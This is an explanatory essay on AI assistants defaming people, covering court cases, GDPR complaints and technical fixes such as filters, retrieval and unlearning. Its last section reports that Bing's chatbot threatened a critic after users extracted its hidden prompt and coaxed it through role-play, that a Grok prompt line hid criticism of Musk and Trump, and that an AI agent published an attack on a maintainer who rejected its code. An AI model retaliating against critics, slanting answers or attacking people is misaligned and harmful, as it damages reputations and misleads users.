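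The decision is short, and xAI's silence made it easier to reach. It concerned a public post, so it doesn't show how the court would treat a private conversation. The claim was also much milder than an accusation of an invented crime. Many respectable organisations receive public money, and the claim was damaging mainly because it appeared in a list of groups that supposedly couldn't manage without that money. Voters have a legitimate interest in who funds Campact, because it is a political organisation. That makes a wrong answer worse, but it also means an assistant shouldn't respond to such orders by refusing all questions about political funding.

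### German rulings in Google's favour

Google has won two German cases over AI Overviews, though neither was about defamation. Four days after the Munich ruling, Berlin Regional Court II rejected a perfume company's complaint about Overviews that listed cheaper "scent twins" of its perfumes, with links to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the decisions, explains that the question was whether Google had used the company's trademarks in its own commercial communication. The court thought users would see the Overviews as a search format, not as Google's own advertising. The text largely matched the ordinary search results, and each statement had a link.

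SKW Schwarz doesn't think the decisions necessarily conflict. In its view, a provider is more likely to be liable as an author the further its text departs from the sources and the more it evaluates them. That is a useful rule of thumb for developers, but it doesn't mean that copying is safe. An Overview that repeats a false accusation from an obscure blog stays close to its source and can still seriously harm the person it names.

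In Frankfurt, a group of doctors sought an order under competition law against a Google AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery, and lost. But according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the judges said an objectively incorrect Overview could amount to an unreasonable obstruction of a competitor. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* says this could give companies another way to challenge false AI text. This route would hardly help a private person who has no business that competes with Google.

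### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax in Canada, confronted the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with a Google AI Overview and cancelled his concert. According to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, MacIsaac alleged in his lawsuit that the Overview falsely listed him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and as being on the national sex offender registry. He said the information came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly.

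Unlike Walters, MacIsaac could identify a reader who believed the accusation and acted on it, the organiser who cancelled his booking. He also described being afraid to go on stage a few days after learning of the Overview, and didn't know how long the label would follow him. The lost fee is easy to calculate, but it would be only a small part of the harm.

He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He argued that Google had published the words itself and was also responsible for a defective design, since it knew or should have known that Overviews could be untrue. In his claim, he compared the software to a human spokesperson and argued that using a program shouldn't reduce Google's liability. Google had said in December that it changes its summaries frequently and uses mistakes to improve the system.

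No court will decide those arguments in this case, because MacIsaac ended his lawsuit. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that the notice ending it was filed on July 29, and *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (The Canadian Press, 2026) confirms the withdrawal. The withdrawal isn't evidence that the accusation was true or that his legal arguments were weak, since people also end lawsuits for other reasons, such as a settlement, a lack of money or the strain of litigation.

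### Brian Hood and Dave Fanning

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, was one of the first people to threaten a libel suit over ChatGPT. Years earlier he had helped expose a bribery scandal at a company owned by Australia's central bank. ChatGPT generated false claims that he was one of the guilty and had gone to prison. As with the court reporter Martin Bernklau, the model linked him to the right scandal but misstated his role. This mistake is especially harmful when it involves a whistleblower, because it may deter others from putting their names to a complaint.

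Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023, but the dispute never reached trial. Australian law generally requires such a letter before a suit and gives the publisher time to offer a correction or compensation. This process suits errors by AI assistants, because many of the people affected want a corrected answer more than a trial. By late 2024, however, ChatGPT was blocking Hood's name, as it did Turley's, so it couldn't tell anyone what he had actually done.

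Australia's High Court has drawn a distinction similar to the one in Munich. In a 2022 case brought by a lawyer, George Defteros, it held that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it. An AI Overview supplies text of its own, so Google would find it harder to use that decision as a defence.

In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and BNN Breaking, a news site that used AI to produce articles, after Microsoft's MSN portal displayed his photograph with a story about a different broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The case concerns a news portal, not an assistant, but it shows that a picture can identify the wrong person even when the text names nobody. Assistants now often place photographs next to their answers about people, so they also need to check who is in the picture.

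### Who has to prove what

In the United States, a person who sues over a statement on a matter of public concern generally has to prove that it was false, while in England, Canada and Australia the speaker has to prove that a defamatory statement was true. The German courts placed a similar burden on the speaker by applying a principle from criminal defamation law, so xAI lost when it offered no evidence.

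This difference matters less for invented convictions than for contested claims. If an assistant says a court convicted Jana Holt of fraud, official records can usually show whether this is true. If it says she stole from a client, and only she and the client know what happened, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant finds 100 accusations, of which 70 are true and 30 false. Documents could prove 40 of the true ones and disprove 20 of the false ones. Nobody can settle the other 40, of which 30 are true and 10 false, and the company knows only what it can prove.

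| Rule the company follows | False accusations it makes | True accusations it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold only what someone can disprove | 10 | 0 |
| Withhold whatever it can't prove | 0 | 30 |

In this example, putting the burden on the company prevents 10 false accusations and suppresses 30 true ones. That is worthwhile only if a false accusation is more than three times as harmful as a suppressed true one. Many people would accept that trade-off for an accusation of theft against an accountant, but they might not for an accusation of corruption against a minister.

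### How much harm, whose fault, and how soon

In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants to show serious harm to their reputation, a rule introduced to discourage trivial claims. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider a statement's actual or likely effect, not just how damaging the words sound. A for-profit company must show serious financial loss. Most Australian states adopted a serious harm test in 2021, and larger companies there generally can't sue for defamation. Germany has no equivalent threshold, so Campact could get an order over a claim about its funding without proving that it had lost any supporters.

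The German courts also required less evidence about readers. In Munich, emailed copies of the Overviews and a printout of a later results page helped show that the text had appeared, and the publishers didn't have to find a customer who had believed it. A private person with only a few screenshots would be far better off there than in an American court.

Countries also differ on when a speaker must be at fault. A German court can order a company to stop even if the company was not careless, although damages normally require at least negligence. In England and Canada, a speaker can owe damages for an innocent mistake, subject to defences for responsible publication on matters of public interest. The English defence requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. A company might therefore lose this defence if no human there knew about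 the statement, whereas the same fact helps an American defendant against a claim of actual malice.

Speed may matter most to the person accused. The Hamburg order came 48 days after Grok's post, and the Munich judgment came 115 days after the publishers' first letter. Starbuck waited about nine months to learn only that his case against Google could continue. American courts almost never ban a statement before trial, because they regard such bans as a serious threat to free speech. English judges also usually refuse if the defendant intends to prove the statement true. But a company whose model has invented a conviction can hardly claim in good faith that it will do so, so the English rule may protect it less than it protects a newspaper.

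Judges decide quick court orders on limited evidence, and a politician could seek one to suppress an accurate report during an election campaign. These orders are easier to justify when the falsehood is simple to check, as with an invented conviction, than when witnesses disagree.

### One false sentence in five systems

Suppose an assistant falsely tells several prospective clients that Jana Holt, the accountant, has been convicted of fraud, and one of them goes elsewhere. The table shows how the general rules apply to her as a private person, leaving out special protections for online services. It includes Japan because truth alone isn't a complete defence there.

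| System | Truth or falsity | Harm to reputation | Fault | Order before trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | She usually proves it false | Required, though some states presume it for accusations of crime | At least negligence | Almost never |
| Germany | The company proves it true | No separate test of seriousness | None for an order; usually negligence for damages | Available within weeks |
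| England | The company proves it true | Serious harm, actual or likely | None, but a public interest defence exists | Rare, unless clearly false |
| Canada | The company proves it true | Presumed | None, but a responsible communication defence exists | Rare |
| Japan | The company proves truth and a public interest purpose | Lower standing in society | Reasonable grounds for belief can excuse an error | Exceptional |

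She could show in all five legal systems that the sentence is false. Evidence that she lost a client would help her most in the United States and England, where she may have to prove harm. If she wants the assistant to stop repeating it before more clients leave, the quickest remedy is in Germany.

The legal systems also differ over her namesake, about whom the statement is true. An American court would rarely hold anyone liable for accurately reporting a conviction from public records. In England, someone who maliciously reveals a conviction that is legally "spent" because enough time has passed can lose the defence of truth. In 1973 Germany's Constitutional Court stopped a television film that named a man convicted in a notorious murder case, because he was due for release and the film could have hindered his return to society. Japan's Supreme Court upheld damages in 1994 for a man whose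 old conviction had appeared in a non-fiction book. An assistant that checks only whether a statement is true would satisfy American law but could still break the law in the other three countries.

### The strictest rule everywhere

A company that offers one assistant worldwide could apply the strictest law to every answer. This has some appeal, since people would get the same protection in Ohio as in Munich, and engineers would have only one set of rules to test.

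No country is the strictest on every point. Germany makes it easy to get a quick court order, while Japan gives less weight to truth alone. A company that combined the most restrictive part of each system would create a rule that no country has adopted, without the defences and exceptions that make the separate laws tolerable. Its assistant would withhold unproven but well-reported allegations against ministers, and perhaps old convictions that a family hiring a carer needs to know about.

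Following the strictest country's rule everywhere would also spread bad laws. Thailand imprisons people for insulting its monarch, so an assistant would have to refuse when a student in Canada asked for criticism of the Thai king. A company could ignore laws like that, but it would then be choosing among laws by its own editorial judgment and would no longer be following the strictest rule.

### Different rules by location

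The company could instead adjust its answers to the local law, but it would have to decide whose location counts. An assistant usually knows roughly where its user is, but the publishers could sue in Munich because their business was there. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the Hamburg court relied on a German-language post aimed at German users, not simply on the fact that people in Germany could use X and Grok. If a user in Ohio asks in German about an accountant in Leeds, three legal systems might be relevant, and the assistant may not know that the accountant lives in Leeds.

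Rules based on a user's location also protect people only weakly against falsehoods. The sentence about Jana Holt is untrue everywhere, and an American user can send a screenshot of it to her accounting clients in seconds. A company that checks accusations for German users but not for Americans would be treating her reputation as worth less when an American asks.

They make more sense for true information that a particular country restricts, such as a spent conviction or a name that a court has ordered the media not to publish. If a local law stops the assistant from answering, the assistant should say so where it lawfully can. Otherwise, users may assume that nothing happened.

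### One editorial standard for most countries

The company could also apply one strict standard for accusations in every country, with local exceptions. Before repeating a serious accusation, the assistant would need a reliable source and would have to check that it has the right person, what the accusation's legal status is, and whether the person denies it. It would check again after a credible complaint. The assistant could still provide well-supported criticism of powerful people.

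The disputes above give a rough idea of which checks would catch such errors. Comparing the Munich Overviews with their linked pages should have removed the connection to the other businesses, because no page contained it. An identity check should have stopped Google's system from linking MacIsaac to the record of a man who shared only his last name. Grok attributed its list to a news programme and parliamentary reports in general, so requiring one specific source on Campact's funding might have exposed the error. Hood's name did appear in reports of the scandal, so the system would have needed to check his role.

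This approach is the best of the three, but it doesn't make every answer lawful. In England, as in the United States, a statement such as "a former client alleges that she stole money" can be risky even when the attribution is accurate. The standard would also exclude some true accusations that have no reliable source, and the extra checks would make answers slower and more expensive. The company should therefore reserve the checks for claims that could seriously harm someone, and not use them for questions such as when a restaurant opens.

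The standard would not be enough to comply with an order like the one in Munich either. A model may repeat a banned claim months after the company thought it had corrected the error, and each breach can bring a fine. The company therefore also needs a filter like the one Volokh proposes for known falsehoods, though the filter should still let the assistant explain that the accusation was false.

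## Data protection complaints and attempts to correct a model

A court can order a company to stop publishing a false sentence, but the company still has to find a way to stop its model from generating it. People in the European Union and Norway can seek the same remedy without a lawsuit by complaining to a regulator under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

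### What the GDPR adds to defamation law

The GDPR covers personal data, information relating to an identifiable living person. Its accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires companies to keep this data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

Under the right of access, people can ask a company what data it processes about them and where the data came from. They can have false data corrected under the right to rectification and, in some circumstances, have data deleted under the right to erasure. The company normally has a month to comply, and can extend this by two months. If it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator, which can order a correction. The regulator can also fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to an article reposted by the Business & Human Rights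 Resource Centre.

A person who complains under the GDPR doesn't have to show that anyone else read the statement, that it harmed their reputation, or that the company was careless. The complaint can therefore be about a wrong birthday, or about a false answer that only that person has seen. It also puts the company on notice, which may help to prove fault if the person later sues for defamation.

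Erasure has limits, because the GDPR also protects freedom of expression and information. Search engines have dealt with this conflict since 2014, when the EU's highest court let people ask them to remove certain pages from the results for their name. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites research in which Google received an average of 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals. Nearly half fell into categories such as professional information and wrongdoing, where Google approved between 3% and 34% of requests. An assistant that granted every request would withhold a lot of information that Google decided the public should still be able to find.

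### Inaccurate answers and the contents of a model

Italy's regulator temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because of its inaccuracy. A few weeks later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. According to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024), the taskforce found that OpenAI's transparency measures helped users avoid misreading the output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". CPO Magazine reports that the taskforce set a high standard because users were very likely to take the output as fact despite the disclaimers. The judge in Walters v. OpenAI gave such disclaimers much more weight. The taskforce's view was preliminary, and it didn't say how accurate an assistant has to be.

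Regulators disagree about whether the model itself contains personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI), argues that it doesn't. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and stores numbers that describe how fragments tend to go together. A library card number is personal data because the library's records connect it to a reader, but a fragment such as "ller" isn't connected to anybody. The regulator accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but argues that doing so takes disproportionate effort and that a model may produce a true detail by coincidence.

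On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for an assistant's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position on what models contain.

Pesch (2025), a law professor, disagrees in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a response to a German consultation. Researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant general models, and asking "Who is…" can be enough to obtain some. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats models as personal data because they memorize parts of their training text word for word or nearly so. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), accepts that models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

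The Hamburg regulator distinguishes models from encrypted files, which also contain no readable names, on the grounds that a key can restore an encrypted text completely but nothing can restore a model's whole training set. That is true, but the difference hardly matters to a woman if a model reliably gives her home address.

The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in December 2024. It said, in a passage Staufer quotes, that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so companies have to assess whether anyone could extract the data by means they are reasonably likely to use. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) makes the answer depend on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The Hamburg regulator may have given up its view during a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training,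 according to Pesch, who cites two unnamed sources.

If a model contains personal data, the right to erasure may apply to the model itself and to everyone who keeps a copy. If not, a company might satisfy the law by filtering what users see. This dispute matters less for false accusations than for leaked addresses, because even the Hamburg regulator accepts that the law covers an assistant's output.

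Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), suggests that whether an invented statement counts as data about the person depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. That seems a sensible test. A user who requests a crime story will read it as fiction, while an answer that gives a town, a date and a prison sentence looks like a report.

### Holmen's complaint and two others

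Most of the known complaints come from noyb, a campaign group in Vienna whose managing director is the lawyer Max Schrems. The first, in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT repeatedly gave for an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers about his name, but only by hiding everything about him.

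The second complaint involved a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer, in which ChatGPT said that two of Holmen's sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he had been "convicted of murdering his two sons" and of trying to murder a third. ChatGPT added that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison and that the case had shocked the nation.

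Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does have three sons, his home town is Trondheim, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint describes this mixture of real and invented details as the main danger. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

It isn't clear where the true details came from. The training data may have included something about him, or the model may have guessed, since his name is Norwegian and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. The source affects the remedy, because a company can try to remove a detail that the model memorized, but there may be nothing to remove if the model guessed.

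When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he received a template reply. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine and argued that the case should stay in Norway, because OpenAI's Irish office mainly handled sales and had no real control over the model. That argument failed, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead by June 2025.

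The third complaint, from September 2025, concerned a Lithuanian company that sells AI-written "reputation reports" about people to anyone who pays. noyb's *Whitebridge.ai* (2025) says reports on the two complainants contained false warnings about "sexual nudity" and "dangerous political content". When they asked for corrections, the company demanded a special electronic signature that EU law doesn't require.

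| Complaint | Filed | Latest public status found |
|---|---|---|
| Schrems's date of birth | Austria, April 2024 | Pending, about October 2026 |
| Holmen | Norway, March 2025 | Pending in Ireland, November 2026 |
| Whitebridge reports | Lithuania, September 2025 | Replaced by the regulator's own investigation, August 2026 |

The first two dates come from noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, and from its page on Holmen. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Lithuanian regulator dropped the individual complaint and opened a wider inquiry because it thought the problem could affect many people. The regulator has promised to tell noyb the result, which noyb could then appeal.

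A GDPR complaint costs little to file but is slow. Campact got its court order against xAI within weeks, while Holmen had waited 20 months without a decision on his complaint. According to the noyb report, only 1.3% of cases before EU regulators from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, and only 0.26% in Ireland. These figures understate what complaints achieve, because a regulator can help someone without fining anybody, but they suggest that companies have little reason to fear a fine.

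In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to data protection law that, according to noyb, would narrow the definition of personal data and let companies reject access requests made for purposes other than data protection. An AI company might then be able to reject an access request from someone who wanted records to prepare a libel suit.

### Blocking a name

The simplest repair is to leave the model unchanged and add a separate program that stops the answer when it finds a particular name in the conversation. This is quick, it works however the model phrases the accusation, and the company can test it in minutes.

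ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" in late 2024 shows how blocking a name can cause problems for other people who share it. Users speculated that the block was for an heir to the Rothschild banking family or a theatre historian, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer, if any, it was for. A customer called David Mayer couldn't get ChatGPT to write a covering letter with his own name at the bottom. OpenAI soon lifted the block, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but blocks on other names remained, including Turley's.

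A name filter also won't catch a description such as "the accountant on Mill Street", which may be enough for a neighbour to identify the person. And if an assistant stops whenever a blocked name appears, anyone who can edit a web page can prevent the assistant from summarising it by adding that name.

noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that hiding false data isn't enough because the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shares. This objection assumes that the model contains the false data, which is doubtful for an invented murder. Blocking still leaves Holmen without an accurate answer about himself, although for a man with no public role, "I have no reliable information about him" may be the most accurate answer available.

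### Blocking one false claim

A narrower filter would let ChatGPT discuss Holmen but stop it from calling him a murderer. The company would keep a list of claims it knows to be false. Before the user sees an answer, a second program, usually another model, would check whether the answer asserts one of them. If it does, the system could remove the sentence or rewrite the answer.

No public test appears to have measured how well this filtering works for accusations against real people. If the filter confused denials with endorsements, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in the SafePyramid test, it would block the sentence a worried neighbour needs to read, "Holmen was never accused of murder".

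The filter also depends on the model repeating the same false claim. In an invented example, 20% of a model's answers about a man falsely link him to a crime. If nine in ten of those answers mention the same murder, blocking that claim cuts the rate to 2%. If the crime is instead random, drawn from 50 possibilities, blocking one of them only cuts the rate to 19.6%. A broader filter could block any crime attributed to him without a source. That would work in both cases, but it would no longer target a single claim.

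Filters can also fail when two people share a name. If an accountant named Jana Holt asks a company to block the false claim "Jana Holt has a fraud conviction", the filter will also suppress that claim about another Jana Holt, for whom it is true. To tell the two women apart, the company would have to store more about the accountant, so she would have to give it more personal data to stop it from misdescribing her.

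### Giving the assistant a better source

ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people, according to noyb. This is only one case, reported by the group that complained, but it is encouraging because noyb had no reason to make OpenAI's product look better. The model no longer had to produce a biography from memory, so it was less likely to invent one.

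Retrieval doesn't change the model's own tendencies, which can return if the user turns search off, if a developer uses the same model without search, or if the search finds nothing and the model answers anyway. The old conversation also remained available at its link.

The remedy works only if there is a useful page about the person to find. A private person must either publish nothing or post a page with the words "I am not a murderer", which would spread the accusation to people who had never heard it. Holmen's complaint had a similar drawback. News coverage of it put his name and the word "murder" together in real articles, which an error-prone system could misread. Copilot apparently made this kind of mistake about the court reporter Martin Bernklau.

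A company could instead keep its own list of corrections and give the model the relevant ones when it answers a question. It would need to verify them, because a convicted fraudster could submit a false one. OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data, and The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* predicted that the form would limit the damage but not solve the problem.

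### Making a model lose a fact

Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer has a particular piece of information. The developer prepares one set of information to remove and another to keep. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the first set, but this is too expensive to do for every complaint.

Staufer describes several methods that need less computation. A developer can train the existing model a little further, penalising it when it reproduces the unwanted fact, or look for the parts of the network that help to recall the fact and alter or disable them. Neither method is guaranteed to work, and people can often recover the information by training the model further or by writing prompts that get around its safeguards. Facts are also connected, so a model that no longer states where a man works may still name him when someone asks who runs the company.

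Pesch thinks companies exaggerate when they say that removing personal data from a model is impossible, since it is usually just laborious. But removing one person's data can make other people's data easier to extract, so a filter may sometimes protect people better.

Before a developer can remove a fact from a model, somebody has to find out whether the model contains it. Staufer's WikiMem contains more than 5,000 test sentences about 243 properties recorded in Wikidata, including occupation, spouse, hair colour and criminal convictions. One sentence might be "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris". The test replaces Paris with 100 alternatives and checks which version the model gives the highest probability.

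A model might prefer Paris only because the name looks French, so the test compares the real name with scrambled versions of it, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". At the setting Staufer used, the formula simplifies to

score = average of L(similar names, value) − L(real name, value)

where L measures how unexpected the model finds the whole sentence (its negative log-likelihood). The score is high when the sentence is much less surprising with the real name than with the scrambled ones. If the true value gets the highest score, the model counts as having memorized the fact for that wording. A scrambled name may look less French than the original, so the correction is probably incomplete.

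Staufer tested 15 open models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people. Half of the people had a large web presence and half a small one, judged by their Wikipedia articles' views, length and number of languages. The test covered each person's occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender, with 11 wordings for each.

| Model | Memorization rate, well-known people | Memorization rate, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with nothing memorized |
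|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Every model did better on well-known people. The smallest models memorized little, and Staufer reports that memorization generally rose with size. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had memorized less about lesser-known people (18.7%) than the 8-billion-parameter version. Larger models still tended to favor the right answer by a wider margin.

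These rates are strict because they depend on a model giving the same answer however the sentence is worded. If one successful wording is enough, the smaller Llama's rate for well-known people rises above 80%. Staufer suggests that this looser standard may fit the GDPR better, since the legal test is whether someone could obtain the data by means reasonably likely to be used. Under either standard, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models keep only general patterns of language.

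The results are much weaker evidence about someone like the accountant. All 200 people have Wikidata entries, the prompts were in English, and Staufer didn't test these people on the property for criminal convictions. Staufer was also looking for true facts that a model had memorized, while Holmen's problem was a false claim that a model had made up.

### Why an invented fact is harder to erase

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported that Holmen was a murderer and a model memorized the article. A developer could include the article in the data the model is trained to forget, then test whether the model still gave "murderer" a higher probability than other descriptions of him.

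As far as anyone knows, there was no such article. The model probably produced the story from things it had learned about Norwegian names, family tragedies and how newspapers describe them. It needs that knowledge to answer questions about real murders, so a developer can't simply remove it. noyb says Holmen can't be sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Even that might not help, because a new model trained on no text about him could still invent a crime for him, perhaps a different one.

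Removing a model's information about a person could even make things worse. If the model loses a man's real occupation but still treats his name as familiar, it has less information to draw on but is just as likely to answer questions about him. It would be better to train the model to recognise when it has too little information about him and to say so. If this works for people in general, they would not have to complain first.

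Success is also hard to verify. Pesch points out that no method reliably detects invented facts, let alone counts them. A tester who checks a few hundred answers, as in the hand tests of Apertus, can easily miss a rare falsehood. The tester would also have to check for accusations of other crimes, and repeat the work for each new model.

A false claim that a model makes up about a person can later enter training data, because a user may post the answer online or the company may train its next model on the conversation. A developer could then remove the source, but by that time the claim may also have spread to other companies' training data.

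### Withdrawing the model

The most drastic way to correct a model is to stop offering it. In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of small models that anyone can download. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had described a state trooper's allegations from a 1987 campaign. There were no such allegations, the links Gemma gave didn't support them, and the campaign took place in 1998.

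Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said it had meant Gemma for developers, not for factual questions from the public. The distinction is reasonable, because a small model without web search is badly suited to questions about people, and a website with a chat box encourages users to ask such questions.

The withdrawal stopped Gemma from repeating the story on that website, but it also stopped people from using the model there for anything else, including tasks that involved no real people. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and, as with Apertus, the company had no control over copies that people had already downloaded.

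Google acted within days of a senator's letter, while Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing his children, got a template reply. Withdrawing a model for every credible complaint would leave the public with no assistants, so companies will do it rarely, and probably for people who can attract attention. Private people depend on companies checking ordinary complaints as carefully as they would a senator's letter.

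## How assistants treat critics and opponents

When someone publicly criticizes an assistant, the company that makes it has an interest in how the assistant describes them. If it describes them badly, the cause may be revenge, a stray instruction or the ordinary errors assistants make about everyone, and a single answer rarely shows which.

### Where a slant could come from

An assistant's hostility towards a critic probably stems partly from coverage of their dispute. When a journalist criticises an assistant, other people write about it, and a model may later learn from that text or find it in a search. If the text portrays the assistant as a character with a grudge, the model may write what such a character would say next.

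A company can slant its assistant's answers about a critic or rival by adding a line to the system prompt, even if that person has never mentioned the assistant. Training could also teach a model to favour its maker without anyone intending it.

When someone sues the company that makes an assistant, news reports repeat the company's defence, and its lawyers may prefer the assistant to say as little as possible. ChatGPT eventually blocked the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google alleges deliberate bias. Calvert (2026) examines this theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. But the answers Starbuck is suing over came before the suit, so they can't have been a response to it.

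Finally, a person who has no quarrel with anyone may refuse something that an AI agent needs to finish a task. The agent can take actions as well as answer questions, so it may pressure that person or publish something about them.

### Bing and the people who wrote about it

Microsoft announced its AI-powered Bing on February 7, 2023. Within days, users had tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions and its code name, Sydney. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* gives a timeline of what followed. The technology site Ars Technica reported the leak on February 10. Four days later, it reported that when people showed Bing the first article, Bing called it a hoax, although the article was accurate.

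Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published some of Bing's instructions, asked it for its honest opinion of him. Bing looked him up and called him a threat to its security and privacy. It also wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison used as a headline on February 15.

The model can't have learned about these disputes in training, because they were only a few days old. It got the facts from web pages and users. The hostile tone probably came from older text. Fiction has many computers that turn on people who threaten them, and a chatbot that has just read about an attack on itself is in a situation like the start of one of those stories.

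Users could also encourage the hostility. The newsletter Stratechery published a conversation from the same month in which Bing said it would not retaliate against a man even if he harmed it, because retaliating would break its rules. The user asked what it would do without rules, and Bing again declined. The user then told it to pretend to be Sydney and said the rules did not apply. A threat in reply to that request would be much weaker evidence of how Bing treated its critics than its reply to von Hagen, who had asked only for an opinion.

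### Kevin Roose's reputation among later chatbots

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to Sydney for two hours on Valentine's Day 2023, and his account appeared two days later. The following year, Roose recalled in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Sydney had urged him to leave his wife.

For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots that seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. In an extract on Longreads, he writes that a version of Meta's Llama 3, when asked "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?", produced several bitter paragraphs that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose." Llama 3 had no connection with Microsoft or Bing and came out more than a year after the Sydney episode.

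Roose suspects that the models came to treat him as a threat because they were trained on coverage of Sydney that linked his name to a chatbot's public disgrace. This is plausible, and it would mean that a critic of one company's product can get worse treatment from a competitor's product, even if neither company has done anything to him.

The evidence is thin, though. Readers had little reason to send Roose a screenshot of a chatbot that described him politely. The wording of the question to Llama 3 also implied that the model had feelings about Roose, and "these days" suggested that those feelings had changed. Llama 3 might have written a rant about any well-known journalist. Someone could have checked this by asking the same question several hundred times about Roose and about other technology columnists.

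Roose later tried to repair the damage to how chatbots described him. The *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* lists his 2024 article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, whose subtitle describes "a new world of AI manipulation". A technique that helps a wrongly maligned columnist would also help a fraudster, so a company shouldn't rely on critics to fix their own descriptions.

### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

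In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), the line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". The Decoder (2025) reports that Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said xAI reversed it after users complained.

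The instruction removed critics' evidence before Grok wrote its answer, although it named no critics and didn't tell Grok to say anything false. A user who asked who spreads misinformation on X could have received accurate statements about other people, with no sign that Grok had excluded two names. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not have exposed the omission.

Users caught the instruction because xAI let them see the prompt. Otherwise, they would have had to infer it from a pattern of omissions. Babuschkin's explanation may be true, but it is not reassuring that one new employee could change how Grok described xAI's owner to every user.

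Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues. But a model can contradict its owner on policy and still protect the owner's reputation, so these answers don't show whether Grok treated Musk's critics fairly.

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The instruction mentions neither Musk nor xAI, but if most criticism of a company reaches the public through journalists, telling its assistant to distrust them also protects the company.

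### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to speed up part of the code. The project requires a human who understands each contribution, so Shambaugh closed the request. The agent responded with a public blog post attacking him by name, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates to February 11.

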